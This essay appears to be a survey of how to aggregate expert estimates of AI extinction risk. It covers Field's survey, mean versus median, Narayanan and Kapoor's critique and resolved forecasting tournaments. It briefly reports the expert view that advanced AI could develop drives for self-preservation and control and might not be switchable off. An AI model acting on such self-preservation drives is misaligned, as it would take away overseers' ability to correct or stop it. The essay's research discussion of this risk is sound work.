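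*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level, to find out what worried and unworried experts know. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

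The experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. If answers about extinction come from two similar groups, their average may not reflect the views of either.

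The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Another is scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

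Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, the high answers in a survey may deserve more weight than their share of the responses.

However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Safety researchers alone could have produced most of this correlation. They made up 9 percent of the sample and agreed much less than the others that the risks are overstated. If they also knew the concept better by 1.5 standard deviations, the correlation would be about −0.18 even with no connection among everyone else.

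Concern may also lead people to learn the concepts. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up its vocabulary. Knowing the terms doesn't show that they're right, since people who believe in astrology also tend to know more astrological terms.

One mathematician's experience fits both readings. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that climate change had always worried him more than AI, and that he had resisted reading about AI risk because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He decided to think harder about it after agreeing to advise a colleague's new safety institute. His low concern had evidently kept him from learning the arguments, but he also came to think that people familiar with the subject had long ago answered objections like his old ones.

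An experiment in Field's survey tested whether reading changes minds. Each respondent read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. The changes were small and could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

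The 2022 tournament was a longer test. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that its four months of discussion barely moved either side. If the worried experts had known a decisive fact, like the one about the virus, it should have spread to the others. They may instead have judged the same arguments differently, and a judgment is harder to pass on than a fact. The same reasoning applies to the people who answered close to zero.

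### What the number is for

Mennen defends the mean with a simple model in which you believe that one of several experts has given the right probability, but you don't know which. To get the overall probability, you multiply each expert's answer by the chance that the expert is right, then add the results. If the chances are equal, this gives the mean. For two experts who say 1 percent and 50 percent, it is 25.5 percent.

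The mean is the number to use for weighing expected losses, because an expected loss is a probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Discussing the case for mathematicians working on AI safety, Gowers says that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Similarly, if a government could eliminate a risk by paying a tenth of what the catastrophe would cost, paying would be worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. It would therefore pay if it used the mean for the basic 2023 question (16.2 percent), but not if it used the median (5 percent).

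Bates objects in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates depend on several conditional steps, each uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 percent. But someone who has to act today must also count the less likely cases. If there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the overall risk is 12.6 percent. Knowing the spread is most useful to people who can wait to learn which case is real before taking precautions.

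A stronger objection to Mennen's model is that survey respondents do not each represent a separate hypothesis. They read the same papers and learn from the same colleagues, so a hundred of them may hold only a few distinct views. If 80 people from one school of thought answer 2 percent and 20 from another answer 70 percent, the mean is 15.6 percent. Adding 100 more people from the second school who also answer 70 percent raises the mean to 42.8 percent, although nobody has contributed a new argument. Someone who considers the two schools equally credible should estimate 36 percent in both cases.

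The median also has this problem. In the same example it jumps from 2 to 70 percent, because it depends on how many people from each school take part. Using the mean to calculate expected losses therefore requires assuming that the number of people who hold a view is a fair guide to how likely it is to be right.

The median is the better choice for someone who wants to know what a typical expert thinks. That question is about the experts rather than the risk itself, so an answer of 90 percent should count no more than an answer of 20 percent.

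The share of respondents at or above a threshold is most useful for checking whether experts agree that the risk can be dismissed. In the basic 2023 question, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so there was clearly no such agreement. Many of the other 53 percent answered 5 percent, and few people would ignore a one in twenty chance of extinction, so a threshold of 1 percent would be a better test.

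Field's results show that even the word "dismiss" can mislead. In that survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### Whether pooled guesses are worth anything

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all of these averages as a basis for policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to past cases, as car insurers do, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by having a record of good forecasts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything like it. They conclude that the estimates are guesses and see no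 reason why pooling them should help, since most forecasters may share the same biases.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters' biases to push estimates of the risk up. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment. If this is right, the highest estimates deserve less weight than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

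A good forecasting record doesn't rule out such a bias. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the exact probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The argument is convincing for tiny risks, where an estimate of 1 percent could be thousands of times too high without anyone noticing. It does less to explain the upper tail, because a minimum of 1 percent can't turn a negligible risk into an estimate of 50 percent.

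In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies to the general criticism that experts have no valid basis for such predictions. She agrees that the answers are probably not a reliable forecast, and that experts who disagree this widely must be fairly inaccurate on average. But the answers still refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried. She also argues that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about how harmful it will be, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

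Grace's point about worried researchers holds even if every number is baseless, because it uses the survey as evidence about researchers rather than about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this point. They write that these estimates are mostly a way to signal that some experts consider the risk significant. They don't object to that signal, but they doubt that numbers help convey it. Their example is Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

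This argument supports the median and the shares more than the mean, which a few extreme answers can raise in an otherwise unworried group.

The main disagreement is about whether to act on the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys of researchers and reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. The question is fair because doubts about the evidence apply to low estimates as well as high ones.

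### Forecasts with known outcomes

Researchers can test averaging methods on questions that have since resolved. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. When the researchers combined the first thirty forecasts on each question, the median generally had a better Brier score than the mean, which they attribute to the median's lower sensitivity to outliers. The clearest improvements came from keeping only the forecasters with the best records or the best written reasoning.

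Commenters on Mennen's essay report a similar result from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the median and averaged log odds consistently beat the mean on yes-or-no questions. For forecasts made by AI models, how the forecasts are combined seems to matter less. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the median and the trimmed mean both scored 0.197, while the geometric means of probabilities and of odds both scored 0.194, a difference much smaller than the reported margins of about 0.024. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, averaging log odds didn't consistently beat the ordinary mean.

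The 2022 tournament is closer to the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its questions that now have known outcomes. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. This supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the median is more accurate than the mean.

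Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, compared with 9.7 percent from the superforecasters. The experts, who were the more worried group, may have done better here because they expected more change in general, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they did worse. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million from the superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

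Medians have also done fairly well in more recent forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

These results are little help in choosing which average to use for extinction forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risks. Keeping only the most accurate participants, which worked well in the geopolitical tournament, therefore wouldn't show whether the high or the low estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust.

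Many of the resolved questions from 2022 were about unlikely events that did not happen, which partly explains why individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. A test made up mostly of such events will favour the median over the mean, even if the high answers were reasonable, because the median is usually lower when most answers are low.

Waiting can't solve this problem for extinction forecasts. If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecast of 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and one of 16.2 percent gets 0.026, so the lower forecast scores better whatever the risk was. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. In expectation, 5 percent scores better than 16.2 percent only if the true risk is below 10.6 percent, so we would need to know roughly how large the risk is to choose between them on accuracy.

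Some tests also use conventions that would make no sense for a survey about extinction, where many people answer 0. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from AI models, sets even the mean and the median to 0 if any forecast is 0, or to 50 percent if there is also a forecast of 100.

### The case for publishing every answer

Survey organisers who publish the whole distribution don't have to settle how much weight extreme answers deserve. Readers can calculate whichever statistic suits their purpose. They can also check for signs of noise, such as an unusual number of answers at exactly 50% or 100%, and see whether the answers fall into separate clusters.

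Even a few percentiles can reveal overlap between groups that their medians don't show. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But Narayanan and Kapoor also give the quartiles. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25 percent or less, so at least that many were less worried than the median superforecaster, who answered 0.38 percent. At the other end, a quarter of the AI experts answered 12 percent or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1 percent or less.

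Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with many possible estimates of AI risk. That makes the range of estimates useful too, because an average doesn't show how high or low they go.

If a small survey publishes every answer, colleagues might recognise someone's number, so the organisers need permission, as the Summit on Existential Security had for the 59 answers it released. Journalists will still want one figure for a headline, but a press release could at least put the main figures in one sentence. For the basic 2023 question, it could say that the median was 5 percent, the mean was 16 percent, 47 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, and about one in twenty answered at least 70 percent.

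Respondents' reasons would help more than further statistics in judging whether an extreme answer is careless or well informed. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to check more than 55,000 written explanations for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying the problem. The resulting scores correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.51 and identified weak forecasters better than the best ones. Good reasoning may look different for extinction than for geopolitics, but the method could at least separate answers backed by an argument from those without one. AI Impacts already asks a random subset of its respondents for written answers, so it could try the method in a future round.
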